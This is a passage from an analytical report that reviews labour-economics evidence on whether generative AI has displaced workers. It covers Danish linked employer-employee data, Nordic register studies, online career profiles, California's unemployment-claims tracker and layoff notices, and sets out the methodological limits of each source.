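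The payroll evidence on AI so far points to reduced hiring of young people and few extra layoffs, which resembles the Swedish case more than the telephone exchanges. But Edin and colleagues excluded workers under 25 and could not identify people who would have entered a declining occupation but never did. The telephone study covered such people and found that a collapse in entry-level hiring need not lower a generation's employment. Relying on that precedent alone would be risky, because it depended on strong demand for the same kind of worker in other offices and shops, and did not hold where the Depression had destroyed that demand.

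Studies can also end too early to detect harm. With the full set of controls, Swedish workers in declining occupations showed no earnings loss for the first five to ten years, probably because most of the decline had not yet happened. A study of Swedish typists that ended in 1989 would have found them doing fine. ChatGPT has been available for only four years, so current studies of AI's effects on workers may have the same problem.

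## Employer-employee data linked to AI use

The Swedish and telephone studies could compare an occupation's decline with what happened to its workers because decades had passed and records of both survived. For AI, the nearest equivalent is matched employer-employee data, which link each worker to an employer, combined with information on who uses AI. Researchers can then compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not, instead of giving every worker in an occupation the same exposure score. They can also distinguish workers who stayed with an employer from those who left and those who joined later.

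Suppose two banks, A and B, each employ 100 customer service agents at the same pay. Only bank A introduces an AI system.

| | Bank A (adopts AI) | Bank B (does not) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Agents who leave | 25 | 15 |
| New hires | 15 | 5 |
| Agents a year later | 90 | 90 |
| Leavers' average change in earnings | −20% | +5% |

The 100 people who worked at bank A at the start now earn 5 percent less on average, counting those who left, while bank B's original 100 earn 0.75 percent more. Comparing headcounts would not show this effect of AI, because both banks shrank by a tenth. Comparing only the people who stayed would not show it either if their pay did not change. To find the difference, a researcher has to know which bank adopted AI, who worked there beforehand, and what the leavers earned afterwards.

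### Danish workers and their chatbots

In the most complete study of this kind, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time: software developers, IT support staff, journalists, teachers, office clerks, accountants, financial advisors, and people who work in law, marketing, HR or customer support. For each occupation, they chose workplaces at random and invited the relevant workers, 115,000 in total. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed the main survey round in November and December 2024. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024.

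About a fifth of the people invited ended up in the sample. They were about three years older than the average invitee but had similar earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the size of the prize for taking part to check whether reluctant people would have answered differently. Larger prizes drew in more people, but the answers barely changed.

Chatbot use depended heavily on the employer. Where the employer had taken no initiative, 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7 percent used one daily, compared with 93 and 28 percent where the employer encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and offered training. About 43 percent of workers had an employer that encouraged use, and 6 percent had one that prohibited it. The study measures adoption in two ways, by whether a worker uses chatbots and by whether the employer encourages it.

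For workers, the main comparison uses this equation, slightly simplified:

log earningsᵢₜ = *αᵢ* + *λₜXᵢ* + *βₜAᵢ* + *εᵢₜ*

Here *Aᵢ* equals 1 if worker *i* uses chatbots and 0 otherwise, and *αᵢ* is a worker effect like the one in the Pennsylvania study. *Xᵢ* contains occupation, age, sex and work experience, whose effects *λₜ* can vary by month. *βₜ* is the gap between users and similar non-users in month *t*, minus the same gap in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If a user's monthly pay rises from 40,000 to 44,000 kroner and a non-user's rises from 38,000 to 41,800, both gain 10 percent, so *βₜ* is zero even though the user earns more throughout.

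In Danish data, chatbot users whose employers encouraged use earned about 9 percent more than comparable non-users, and other users earned about 4 percent more. These gaps existed before ChatGPT's release and did not widen afterward beyond the existing trend. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent in either direction two years after the launch. An earlier version (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025) put the limit at 1 percent. The results were the same for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. No single occupation had a significant change, but those estimates are much less precise.

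Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working hours on average, so the 2 percent limit is low enough to show that their pay did not rise in line with the time saved. Among those who saved time, 85 percent spent some of it on other work tasks.

### What happened at encouraging workplaces

To study jobs, Humlum and Vestergaard made the same kind of comparison between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that did not. They found no difference in how total hours changed in the surveyed occupations, and they could rule out effects above 2 percent. Hiring and separation rates did not diverge either.

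The result for young workers bears most directly on the payroll evidence from ADP. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has also fallen in several exposed Danish occupations, including software development, marketing and law. But the share of young workers did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. Since 43 percent of workplaces encouraged use, their adoption could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points, of the decline in the overall share of young workers, which fell about 0.6 points from a base of about 8 percent. At least three-quarters of the decline therefore has some other source, such as a weak economy or employers who stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve.

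The estimate for total hours is precise enough to rule out the dramatic forecasts, but not the largest job losses that the reported time savings could have produced. Encouragement raised the share of workers who used chatbots by about 36 percentage points. If each additional user saved 3 percent of their hours, workplaces that encouraged use saved an extra 1.1 percent or so of all hours compared with other workplaces. Even if managers had cut jobs to match every hour saved, employment would have fallen by only about 1.1 percent, which is within the 2 percent margin.

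The limit on young workers' share is stricter. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, convert it into a ratio of jobs lost to time saved. If all the losses fell on young workers, the Danish results allow job losses equal to at most 34 to 36 percent of the time that chatbots saved. This assumes that workers who took up chatbots because they were encouraged to saved as much time as other users. American occupation counts are considerably less informative on this point. When Meng and Chen reanalyzed two comparisons of occupations in the US household survey, using a different measure of response, they could not rule out that all the time saved had turned into lower employment.

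### Users who changed occupation

Occupation was the only outcome in the registers that changed with chatbot use. By December 2024, users' hours in their latest occupation had risen by about 4 percent of a full-time job more than non-users' hours had, which means more users had recently switched into that occupation. The pattern was strongest in IT support and, to some extent, among office clerks. It was absent in teaching and accounting, which require years of prior education.

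Chatbot users who switched occupations saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of all Danes who had a job in both November 2022 and December 2024, and they tended to move into better-paid occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help people enter new fields by giving them expertise they lack. Switching could also lead to chatbot use, since someone new to IT support has more reason to ask a chatbot for help. In addition, most people in the comparison group did not switch, and people who change occupation by choice often do so for higher pay. Comparing users who switched with non-users who switched would give a better measure of what chatbots contributed.

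These switchers also do not represent displaced workers. Every survey respondent worked in one of the 11 occupations in 2024, so the data include people who moved into those occupations but exclude anyone who had been pushed out of all of them.

### Could the study find a displaced worker?

Humlum and Vestergaard drew their sample of AI users and non-users from people who held a job in an exposed occupation in June 2024. A copywriter who lost a job to ChatGPT in 2023 and had not found similar work by then could not have been invited to the survey. The researchers also dropped about 3,500 of the 30,411 respondents because they did not report working in one of the target occupations by the time of the survey. The register probably listed the wrong occupation for some of them, but others could have lost their jobs in the months between. The finding that users' earnings held up therefore applies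 only to people who were still in exposed work.

Comparing workplaces works better because the register covers every employee in the country. Once a survey response has identified a workplace as encouraging chatbots, researchers can find everyone who worked there earlier. Humlum and Vestergaard followed people who had been at their workplace continuously from January 2021 to November 2022, whether they then stayed or left. These workers' hours, and their chances of remaining in their original occupation, changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This is the best available evidence that chatbot adoption had not displaced large numbers of established workers by the end of 2024.

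The study could miss some job losses. A company that replaced its whole customer support team before June 2024 had no support specialists left to survey, so it could not enter the sample through that occupation. Most people hired in 2021 or 2022 do not count as incumbents, although recent hires are often the first to lose their jobs. The average change could also be near zero even if one incumbent in 100 lost all their work.

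The survey also did not record when each employer began to encourage chatbots, so the study measures all workers' outcomes from the release of ChatGPT. If adoption eventually cuts incumbents' hours by 4 percent, but half of the encouraging employers began too recently for any effect to appear, the average effect would be 2 percent, which is much harder to distinguish from zero.

The data also predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, which can carry out long tasks without a person prompting each step. The chatbots of 2024 mostly helped workers who still did the job themselves.

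### Following incumbents after a firm automates

A study of earlier technology in the Netherlands shows how to deal with some of these problems. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) combined worker records with a direct measure of automation spending by firms in the private non-financial sector. A firm may spend little on automation for years and then a great deal in one year. They treated each such burst as a dated event, followed the people who already worked at the firm, and compared them with workers at firms that had their own burst later.

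This design selects workers before the event, so those who later lose their jobs stay in the sample. The study found that automation made incumbents more likely to leave their employers. Over the next five years, incumbents lost wages worth 9 percent of one year's earnings, mainly because they worked fewer days. Losses were larger at smaller firms, for older workers and for workers with a middle level of education. An earlier version, Bessen, Goos and colleagues' *Automatic Reaction* (2023), found that daily wages changed little and that public benefits made up for only part of the lost income.

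The Dutch loss of 9 percent of a year's pay over five years is small compared with the losses in Pennsylvania, where workers in mass layoffs were still earning 25 percent less than expected six years later. But the Dutch figure is an average for all incumbents, including the many who kept their jobs. If automation pushed out 7 in every 100 and the rest lost nothing, each of the seven lost about 1.3 years of earnings, which is close to the average five-year loss after German workplace closures. If it pushed out more people, each lost less. Bessen and colleagues found that automation displaced far fewer workers than mass layoffs do, and more gradually, so a researcher who looked only for firms that shrank by 30 percent would have missed most of these cases.

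Firms' investments in computers caused no such losses. This difference might help interpret the Danish results. A chatbot that an accountant consults is more like a new computer, while a system that answers customers' calls by itself is more like the automation that displaced Dutch workers. If so, the absence of displacement in 2024 is weak evidence of what will happen once firms buy systems that work by themselves.

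Dating AI adoption by spending would be harder. Employees can use a free chatbot for months before their employer pays for anything, and employers can encourage its use at almost no cost. A large contract for an automated call system would be easier to see in a firm's accounts.

### Finland and Sweden

Two other Nordic countries have registers that identify almost every worker and employer, but the main studies there use occupational exposure because they have no record of which firms adopted AI. Both copy the within-firm design of the ADP study:

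log expected employment = firm-and-month effect + firm-and-exposure-group effect + *γ*

The firm-and-month effect removes anything that affects the whole firm at once, such as a lost contract. The second term removes lasting differences in how many exposed and unexposed workers the firm employs. *γ* then measures how employment in exposed jobs has changed relative to unexposed jobs at the same employer. If a firm goes from 20 to 19 young workers in exposed jobs and stays at 20 in unexposed ones, exposed employment has fallen by 5 percent relative to unexposed employment.

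Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, applied this design to the private sector, using data on about 1.29 million people a month up to September 2025. They found no lasting gap between exposed and unexposed occupations. Employment of 26-to-30-year-olds fell by similar amounts in high- and low-exposure occupations, and earnings in the two groups also moved together. Within firms, young people's employment in exposed jobs rose slightly, if it changed at all. Meanwhile, the share of employed Finns who had recently used generative AI at work rose from 20 percent in 2024 to 37 percent in 2025.

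Results from Sweden look more like those from the United States. *Same Storm, Different Boats*, a March 2026 summary by Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, uses employers' monthly reports to the authorities through June 2025. By then, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen 5.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. The decline was 4.9 percent for those aged 26 to 30, while employment of workers over 50 rose 1.3 percent. The gap was near zero when ChatGPT came out and grew faster over time.

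Sweden also helps separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, because its central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Job advertisements started to fall with the rate increase, so Lodefalk and colleagues attribute the general drop in hiring to monetary policy. The shift away from young workers came later, and when they tested July 2022 as a false release date for ChatGPT, they found no effect. Trends in exposed and unexposed jobs did differ before the actual release, but they report that the differences were small and in the opposite direction to the effect they found.

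It is unclear why the results for Finland and Sweden differ. The Finnish study covers only private employers and sorts occupations using the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, while the Swedish study covers all employers and uses a different index. Differences between the two economies could also contribute. Neither study has data on AI adoption, so neither can show whether firms using AI behaved differently from other firms.

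These studies also do not follow individuals, although the registers would allow it. Like the ADP study, they count positions by age group, so the 5.5 percent decline could reflect people who were never hired, people who moved to unexposed work at the same pay, or people who have no work.

The United States has some of the data needed for a Danish-style study. The Census Bureau surveys firms about their use of AI and keeps the linked worker and employer records behind its statistics on hires and separations. Meng and Chen argue that to know whether employers are shutting out newcomers or shedding existing staff, researchers need data on recruitment, replacement, contracts and separations, linked to AI adoption measured before the employer's decision. Linking firms' survey answers to the Census records would supply part of this, but occupation would still be missing for most workers because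 few states collect it in their wage records.

### Careers reconstructed from online profiles

Companies such as Revelio Labs assemble career histories from online résumés and professional profiles. These histories list each person's employers, job titles and dates, so researchers can follow someone between firms and states and see their occupation in each job.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) uses employer-employee data and job advertisements to compare US firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. It counts firms as adopters if they advertised for "integrators", people whose job is to build AI into the firm's work. According to Kauhanen and Rouvinen's summary, junior employment at adopting firms fell 9 to 10 percent relative to other firms because of slower hiring, not layoffs, while senior employment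 did not change.

This result differs from the Danish one, perhaps because the two studies measure adoption differently. A firm that hires specialists to install AI has probably changed its operations more than one that tells its staff to try ChatGPT. But job advertisements miss firms that adopt off-the-shelf tools, and Humlum and Vestergaard question how well they capture actual use. Firms that recruit AI specialists may also be technology companies that over-hired juniors during the pandemic, in which case the decline would have happened anyway.

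Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, used Revelio's data through June 2026 to study what happens to people who leave their jobs. They looked at office-based industries such as finance, information and professional services, and compared workers by their occupation's exposure to AI. They counted a departure as a job-to-job move if the worker started another job within 90 days, and as a move to persistent non-employment otherwise.

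The annual separation rate fell by 3.0 percentage points more for workers in highly exposed jobs (the 90th percentile) than for those in barely exposed jobs (the 10th percentile). A drop in direct moves to another job accounted for 2.8 points of that difference. Before ChatGPT, about 10 in every 100 workers made such a move each year. Moves to persistent non-employment did not change detectably. Starting pay for new positions fell by 10.8 percent more in highly exposed jobs, and advertised pay by 8.7 percent more. The declines were largest in junior positions, where they also affected people over 40.

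Azar and colleagues conclude that exposed workers have fewer outside opportunities, which lets employers pay less without losing staff. Consistent with this, departures from highly exposed jobs became less sensitive to the employer's pay. Workers who keep their jobs may therefore have lost chances to move to better ones, a loss that would not show up in a study of layoffs. The change would hurt displaced workers more, because they have to accept what is on offer.

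These data are least reliable for the workers who lose the most. Many workers have no online profile, and people who are laid off may leave the old job listed as current for months, so the layoff appears late or not at all. The 90-day rule also groups people who found work after four months with people who never worked again. A gap in a profile could mean unemployment, study, childcare or unlisted freelance work.

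Pay is the larger problem, since people rarely post their salaries. Revelio estimates starting pay for each position from job advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and the Current Population Survey, based on the employer, job title, location, seniority and tenure. If a marketing manager earning $95,000 is laid off and accepts $75,000 for the same job at a similar firm that typically pays $90,000, the data would show a cut of about $5,000 instead of $20,000. Such estimates can show that people are moving into worse-paid kinds of jobs, but not that displaced workers are accepting less than others for the same job.

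*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) reports that global call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Many of those jobs are also exposed to AI, so the workers may face the same risk again. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but the data do not separate workers whose employers adopted them from those who left for other reasons. Without a comparison group, it is also unclear how much pay call center workers who moved on would have lost in any earlier year.

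### When adopters differ from other firms

Firms do not adopt AI at random, which could bias any comparison between adopters and non-adopters. An employer with falling sales might buy AI to cut costs while laying people off, and the comparison would then attribute to AI layoffs that would have happened anyway. A fast-growing firm might adopt AI while hiring, which would hide real displacement. *Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) found that Dutch firms that automate grow faster than those that don't, but their employment growth slows markedly around the time they automate. A simple comparison with non-automating firms could therefore have made automation look good for workers.

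Comparing firms that automate now with firms that automate later removes much of this bias, because both groups automate. It doesn't explain why some firms automated earlier than others. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces that encouraged AI use had followed similar employment paths to other workplaces before ChatGPT. Firms' age, size, productivity and ownership explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Apparently similar firms made different choices, which makes the comparison more credible, but they may still have differed in ways the registers don't record, such as their managers' plans.

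Even if firms adopted AI at random, comparing adopters with non-adopters would have another problem, because one firm's adoption can eliminate jobs at another. Suppose two translation agencies each employ 100 people. The first adopts AI, lowers its prices and takes clients from the second. The first keeps all its staff, while the second lays off 20 people. A comparison of the two would make adoption seem to have raised employment by 20 percent, when it eliminated 20 jobs. Economists call the unmeasured effect on non-adopters the missing intercept, because the comparison shows only the difference between the two groups, not how much employment changed in each.

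Humlum and Vestergaard present evidence against a large effect in 2024. The 11 occupations together kept a steady share of about 20 percent of Danish hours and earnings, which would have dropped if AI had cut jobs broadly. In their survey, 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. Neither finding rules out a severe effect on a small group. Office clerks and teachers made up more than half of employment in the 11 occupations in October 2022, and customer support specialists less than 2 percent. If every customer support job had disappeared, the combined share would have fallen only from 20 to about 19.7 percent. The non-users who answered the survey all still had jobs in exposed occupations, so their answers leave out anyone who had lost one.

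Their other reply is a labor market model in which firms that adopt AI affect their rivals only by changing their own output or hiring. The estimated effects on users' earnings and on adopters' employment are both close to zero, so the effect on rivals should be too. This is a sound argument about wages under the model's assumptions, but those assumptions leave out displacement. Everyone in the model has a job, so it cannot represent workers who become unemployed because a rival firm adopted AI. The model also assumes that AI produces something only when a worker uses it, which fits the chatbots of 2024 much better than it fits agents that work alone.

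Spillovers may explain why the Danish and American results on pay diverge. Humlum and Vestergaard compare users with non-users in the same occupation, so if AI lowered starting pay equally for all accountants, their method would miss the loss. Azar and colleagues compare exposed occupations with unexposed ones, so their estimates would include such a loss, along with the effects of anything else that hurt office workers after 2022. The decline in young Danes' employment could likewise reflect either spillovers from AI or other causes. It was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged AI use, which is good evidence that those employers did not replace young staff with chatbots. This is weaker evidence that AI played no part, because employers who had not yet adopted it could have lost business to those who had, or hired less because they expected to adopt it soon.

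## Layoff notices and unemployment insurance claims

The Danish data on chatbots and jobs end in December 2024. US records of job loss are much more current because people who lose their jobs often apply for unemployment benefits within weeks, and large employers have to warn the state before a mass layoff. In June 2026 California became the first state to publish a running count of benefit claims by AI exposure, and it released its October figures on November 12.

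### How the California tracker works

The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, runs the California AI-Unemployment Tracker with the state agency that pays unemployment benefits. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, describe a method with four steps:

1. A person who has lost a job files a claim and picks their last occupation from a drop-down list. Nobody verifies the answer.
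2. The researchers give that occupation an AI exposure score.
3. They put the claim in the high group if the score is in the top quarter, in the low group if it is in the bottom quarter, and in the middle group otherwise.
4. They add up each group's claims for the month and average the total with those of the previous two months.

The averaging smooths out noise but delays the appearance of real changes. If claims from the high group jumped from 50,000 a month to 56,000 and stayed there, the published figure would be 52,000 in the first month and reach 56,000 in the third.

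The main score is beta, the version of the Eloundou score that gives half weight to tasks needing extra software. Claims scoring at least 0.49 are in the high group. An alternative score uses the share of Claude conversations in December 2024 and January 2025 that concerned an occupation's tasks, so it depends heavily on who uses Claude. Telephone operators score 89.5 percent on beta and zero on the alternative.

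The second step loses some detail. Hyman and colleagues explain in their technical appendix that the claims use an older federal job classification, at a level where one code can cover many modern occupations. They therefore average the scores of those occupations, weighted by how many Californians work in each. The code for computing and account-recording work covers both bookkeepers, who score 0.80, and stock clerks, who score 0.18. The code's weighted average is 0.53, so everyone who files under it counts as highly exposed. A retailer that laid off stock clerks could therefore raise the high-exposure count.

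### Claims since ChatGPT's release

Claims from the three groups have moved roughly in parallel since 2019, leaving aside the pandemic surge. The high group's share has risen slightly.

| Share of initial claims | Low exposure | Middle | High exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 31.1% | 41.0% | 27.8% |
| 2023–2025 | 30.2% | 39.6% | 30.3% |

Hyman and colleagues find no statistically significant increase in the high group's share and no evidence of a statewide surge in AI-related layoffs. Even a clear increase would be hard to interpret, because the tracker counts claims without dividing them by the number of people in each occupation. If an occupation grows from 100,000 to 110,000 workers and 1 percent of them file each month, claims rise by 10 percent even though each worker's risk of filing stays the same.

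Claims rose markedly in some groups. Among people with a bachelor's degree who had worked in highly exposed occupations, claims rose from roughly 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from graduates in low-exposure jobs rose less. Claims from workers in highly exposed occupations also rose by more than 50 percent in the part of the Bay Area that includes San Francisco and Silicon Valley, and stayed higher there than in the rest of the state. This is some evidence that the change in exposed work extends beyond hiring.

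Part of the rise among graduates is probably seasonal, since claims also peaked in July 2022. Claims from exposed and unexposed graduates were also moving differently before ChatGPT came out. Hyman and colleagues put more weight on comparing exposed workers in the Bay Area with exposed workers elsewhere in California, because claims from those two groups had been moving similarly. But technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, are concentrated in the Bay Area, so their later cuts could explain the regional gap without AI. Hyman and colleagues also cannot give margins of error for these comparisons, because they have only one number per group per month. Their regression therefore reproduces each gap exactly and leaves no variation from which to judge the role of chance.

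They argue that pandemic-era causes cannot easily explain why claims stayed high into 2025 and 2026. This is reasonable, but high interest rates or a lasting slump in technology jobs could also have kept claims up.

The latest reading in the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) is for October 2026, when the seasonally adjusted average of high-exposure claims fell by about 700, or 1.3 percent, to 49,800. The average based on the Claude measure fell by 2.0 percent to 64,500. Both changes were within the normal range. The seasonal adjustment can reverse the direction of a change, as it did in September, when the unadjusted average fell by 4.4 percent but the adjusted one rose modestly. Figures for past months can change as the state processes late claims.

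### Six layoffs as a test

To test whether AI layoffs show up in claims data at all, Hyman and colleagues identified some independently of those data. They chose six large employers that had publicly announced AI-driven mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025 and where a link to AI adoption was plausible. They took the dates from the employers' legally required layoff notices.

Before the layoffs, about 100 workers a week from these employers filed claims. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for weeks, and a disproportionate share came from workers in highly exposed occupations. Adjusted for normal turnover, roughly 58 percent of the affected workers had filed within ten weeks.

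This is a useful estimate of sensitivity, the share of real cases that a test picks up, but only for individual workers in large, publicized layoffs. The rate could be lower at small firms, where workers may get less help with claiming. A spike is also much easier to find when one knows which employer to look at and when.

The statewide count would be far less sensitive. If an employer lays off 1,000 people from exposed jobs and 580 of them file claims over ten weeks, they add about 250 claims a month, or 0.5 percent of the high group's total. October's fall of 700 was nearly three times as large, and the lab considered it ordinary. At that claim rate, adding 700 claims a month would take about 1,200 extra layoffs a month. AI could therefore be putting more than 14,000 Californians in exposed jobs out of work each year without pushing the count outside its usual range.

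The test doesn't measure false alarms, because it included no layoffs with other causes. A software company that cuts staff after losing its biggest client would also produce a spike in high-exposure claims, since most of its employees have exposed jobs. If AI caused 10 of 100 layoffs at companies like this, and high-exposure claims visibly rose after 9 of those 10 and 60 of the other 90, AI would be responsible for only 9 of the 69 rises, or 13 percent. Repeating the test on layoffs that similar companies blamed on lost sales would show whether the tracker can distinguish these layoffs from ones caused by AI. The six cases also depend on employers' own accounts of their motives.

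### People who never file, and what happens after a claim

Unemployment insurance covers people who lost a job through no fault of their own and had earned enough beforehand. Many workers in their early twenties have not worked long enough to qualify. Self-employed and gig workers do not qualify, so a freelance illustrator who loses every client does not appear in the claims data. Other people who lose jobs do not claim because they find work quickly, leave the labor force, or do not know that they can, and some are ineligible because of their legal status. The tracker's charts omit claimants aged 16 to 25 because there are too few for stable figures. A graduate who was never hired has no lost job to report, so claims could stay flat even if AI caused all of the reduced hiring of young people in the payroll data.

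Highly paid workers also have less reason to claim. California pays up to half of a person's previous weekly earnings, capped at $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks. Someone who earned $40,000 a year can get half of their pay, but someone who earned $150,000 can get only about 16 percent. Hyman and colleagues point out that many claims nonetheless come from exposed occupations. However, this doesn't show what fraction of exposed workers who lose their jobs file a claim.

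An unemployment insurance claim marks the start of a worker's trajectory but doesn't show whether the worker recovers. One claims processor might start a similar job at the same pay after five weeks, and another might use up 26 weeks of benefits and then accept a job that pays 30 percent less, but each adds one claim to the count. A third who finds a temporary job, loses it and reopens the old claim can add two, because initial claims include reopened ones. To learn which of them recovered, researchers would have to link claimants to later wage records.

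### Unemployment risk before ChatGPT

Claims data can also help show when exposed workers' difficulties began. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly state reports from January 2015 to October 2025, which sort continuing claimants by last occupation into 22 broad groups. The groups' exposure scores range from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computer and mathematical work. The paper combines the claims data with BLS employment counts to estimate unemployment risk, roughly the probability that a worker in a given occupation and state is claiming benefits in a given month. If 2,000 former office workers in a state are claiming and 100,000 people have office jobs there, the risk is about 2 percent. Unlike the California tracker, this measure accounts for the size of each occupation.

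The risk of unemployment has usually been 20 to 80 percent lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. The gap widened during the pandemic, when many exposed workers could work from home, began to narrow sharply in early 2022, and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. Exposed workers' risk started rising months before ChatGPT's release and leveled off afterward, so ChatGPT can't have caused the early part of the rise. GitHub's Copilot, which completes computer code, became publicly available in June 2022, but the risk also rose for office, legal and engineering workers, who had little use for it.

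Frank and colleagues then tested whether interest rates could account for the pattern. When they left rates out of their model, AI exposure was associated with a large and highly significant increase in risk after ChatGPT's release. Once they allowed high rates to affect exposed occupations differently, the AI terms were no longer significant and explained almost none of the remaining variation. Rates began rising eight months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so an analysis that ignored them would find a large AI effect that may not exist.

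Frank and colleagues name other possible causes that also predate ChatGPT, though they don't claim that any one of them was decisive. The pandemic hiring boom was ending, with job postings for software developers peaking in early 2022. From the 2022 tax year, US companies had to spread the deduction for research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years. The shift to remote work is a third possible cause.

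The study gives strong evidence that AI did not start the deterioration, but weaker evidence that it had no part in what followed. Risk could have stayed level after 2022 because the original causes faded while AI took their place. The interest-rate test addresses this only partly, since rates and AI use were both higher after 2022 than before. The data also would not reveal a sharp rise in risk in one occupation, such as customer service, if the rest of the office and administrative group were doing well. In a few states, including California, the risk for computer and mathematical workers rose after ChatGPT's release, and Frank and colleagues accept that timing alone cannot rule out AI there.

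Continuing claims, like the unemployment rate, also rise when people take longer to find work, even if layoffs don't increase. The rising risk could therefore reflect longer job searches as much as additional job losses.

Because claims leave out most new graduates, Frank and colleagues also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class, they compared its share of the jobs in an exposure group with its share of all new jobs:

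job gap = 100 × (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) / share of all jobs

If the class of 2022 accounted for 5 percent of all job starts in a month but only 4 percent of starts in the most exposed jobs, its gap was −20 percent. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse on this measure than the classes of 2013 to 2020, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT came out. The two later classes were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests that the market for graduates had weakened beyond the jobs AI might affect.

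The profile data can also be misleading about recent graduates because they cover a shorter period for the newest classes. In the full sample, graduates of 2023 and 2024 who took exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their classmates, the reverse of earlier years. This reversal disappeared when Frank and colleagues counted only jobs that started within 12 months of graduation for every class.

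The study implies that help aimed only at workers displaced by AI could miss many people who lost jobs exposed to AI for other reasons. Frank and colleagues say their result describes the past and is not a forecast, and their data end before the most capable AI systems of 2026.

### Asking employers on a form

If exposure and timing cannot establish the cause of a layoff, another option is to ask the employer. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws require many employers to announce mass layoffs in advance. New York requires 90 days' notice, so its notices can arrive months before the first unemployment claim. In March 2025 the state's labor department added a checkbox to its form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology.

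In roughly the first year, New York received more than 750 layoff notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. None of the notices cited AI. Either AI is not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or businesses are not reporting it, according to the National Law Review (2026).

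Suppose AI contributed to layoffs at 5 percent of the 162 employers, or about eight of them. If each had an even chance of admitting it, the probability that none would is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 percent. If each had only a one-in-ten chance, the probability is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. The zero is therefore good evidence that AI layoffs were not both fairly common and fairly candidly reported. It is still consistent with there being no AI layoffs in the state, or with hardly any employer being willing to admit to them.

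Employers have little reason to answer candidly, because ticking the box invites bad publicity and gains them nothing. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified this reluctance as an obstacle before the form changed. The question is also vague. A manager who cuts 100 jobs to pay for AI software, or who expects AI to do the work next year, could answer either way. Lawyers do not agree on whether an answer is compulsory. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) calls the checkbox mandatory, while the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Newsweek that the state still needs to clarify this.

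Many layoffs require no notice. New York's main thresholds for notice are 25 full-time employees, if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce, or 250 employees at a site of any size. An employer that lays off 200 people at a site of 1,000 meets neither threshold. The law also covers plant closings, some relocations and some cuts in hours, but not a decision to stop hiring.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI in public

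Public announcements show a very different pattern. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tallies announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 percent of all announced cuts, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. In November, the employers citing AI included insurers and consumer products makers as well as technology companies.

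Here, by contrast, employers have an incentive to cite AI. Telling investors that AI is making the company more efficient sounds better than admitting to falling sales or excessive hiring. Critics call this "AI washing", and Frank and colleagues warn that such claims and studies that date AI's effects to ChatGPT's release can seem to confirm each other. Some employers surely do cut jobs because of AI, but the tally doesn't show how many of the 142,393 jobs would have been cut anyway. Employers that want to avoid a backlash may also leave AI out of their announcements, so the number could be too low as well as too high.

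Even at face value, the tally is small compared with all job losses. It averages about 13,000 cuts a month, while US employers laid off or discharged 1.8 million people in June 2026. The 21 percent is a share of announced cuts, which make up only a few percent of all layoffs.

The tally and California's flat claims count could both be accurate. California has about a ninth of US jobs, so its proportional share of the AI cuts would be around 1,400 a month. At the 58 percent claim rate from the six layoffs, those cuts would add roughly 800 claims a month, about as much as the tracker usually changes from month to month.

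### New reporting rules

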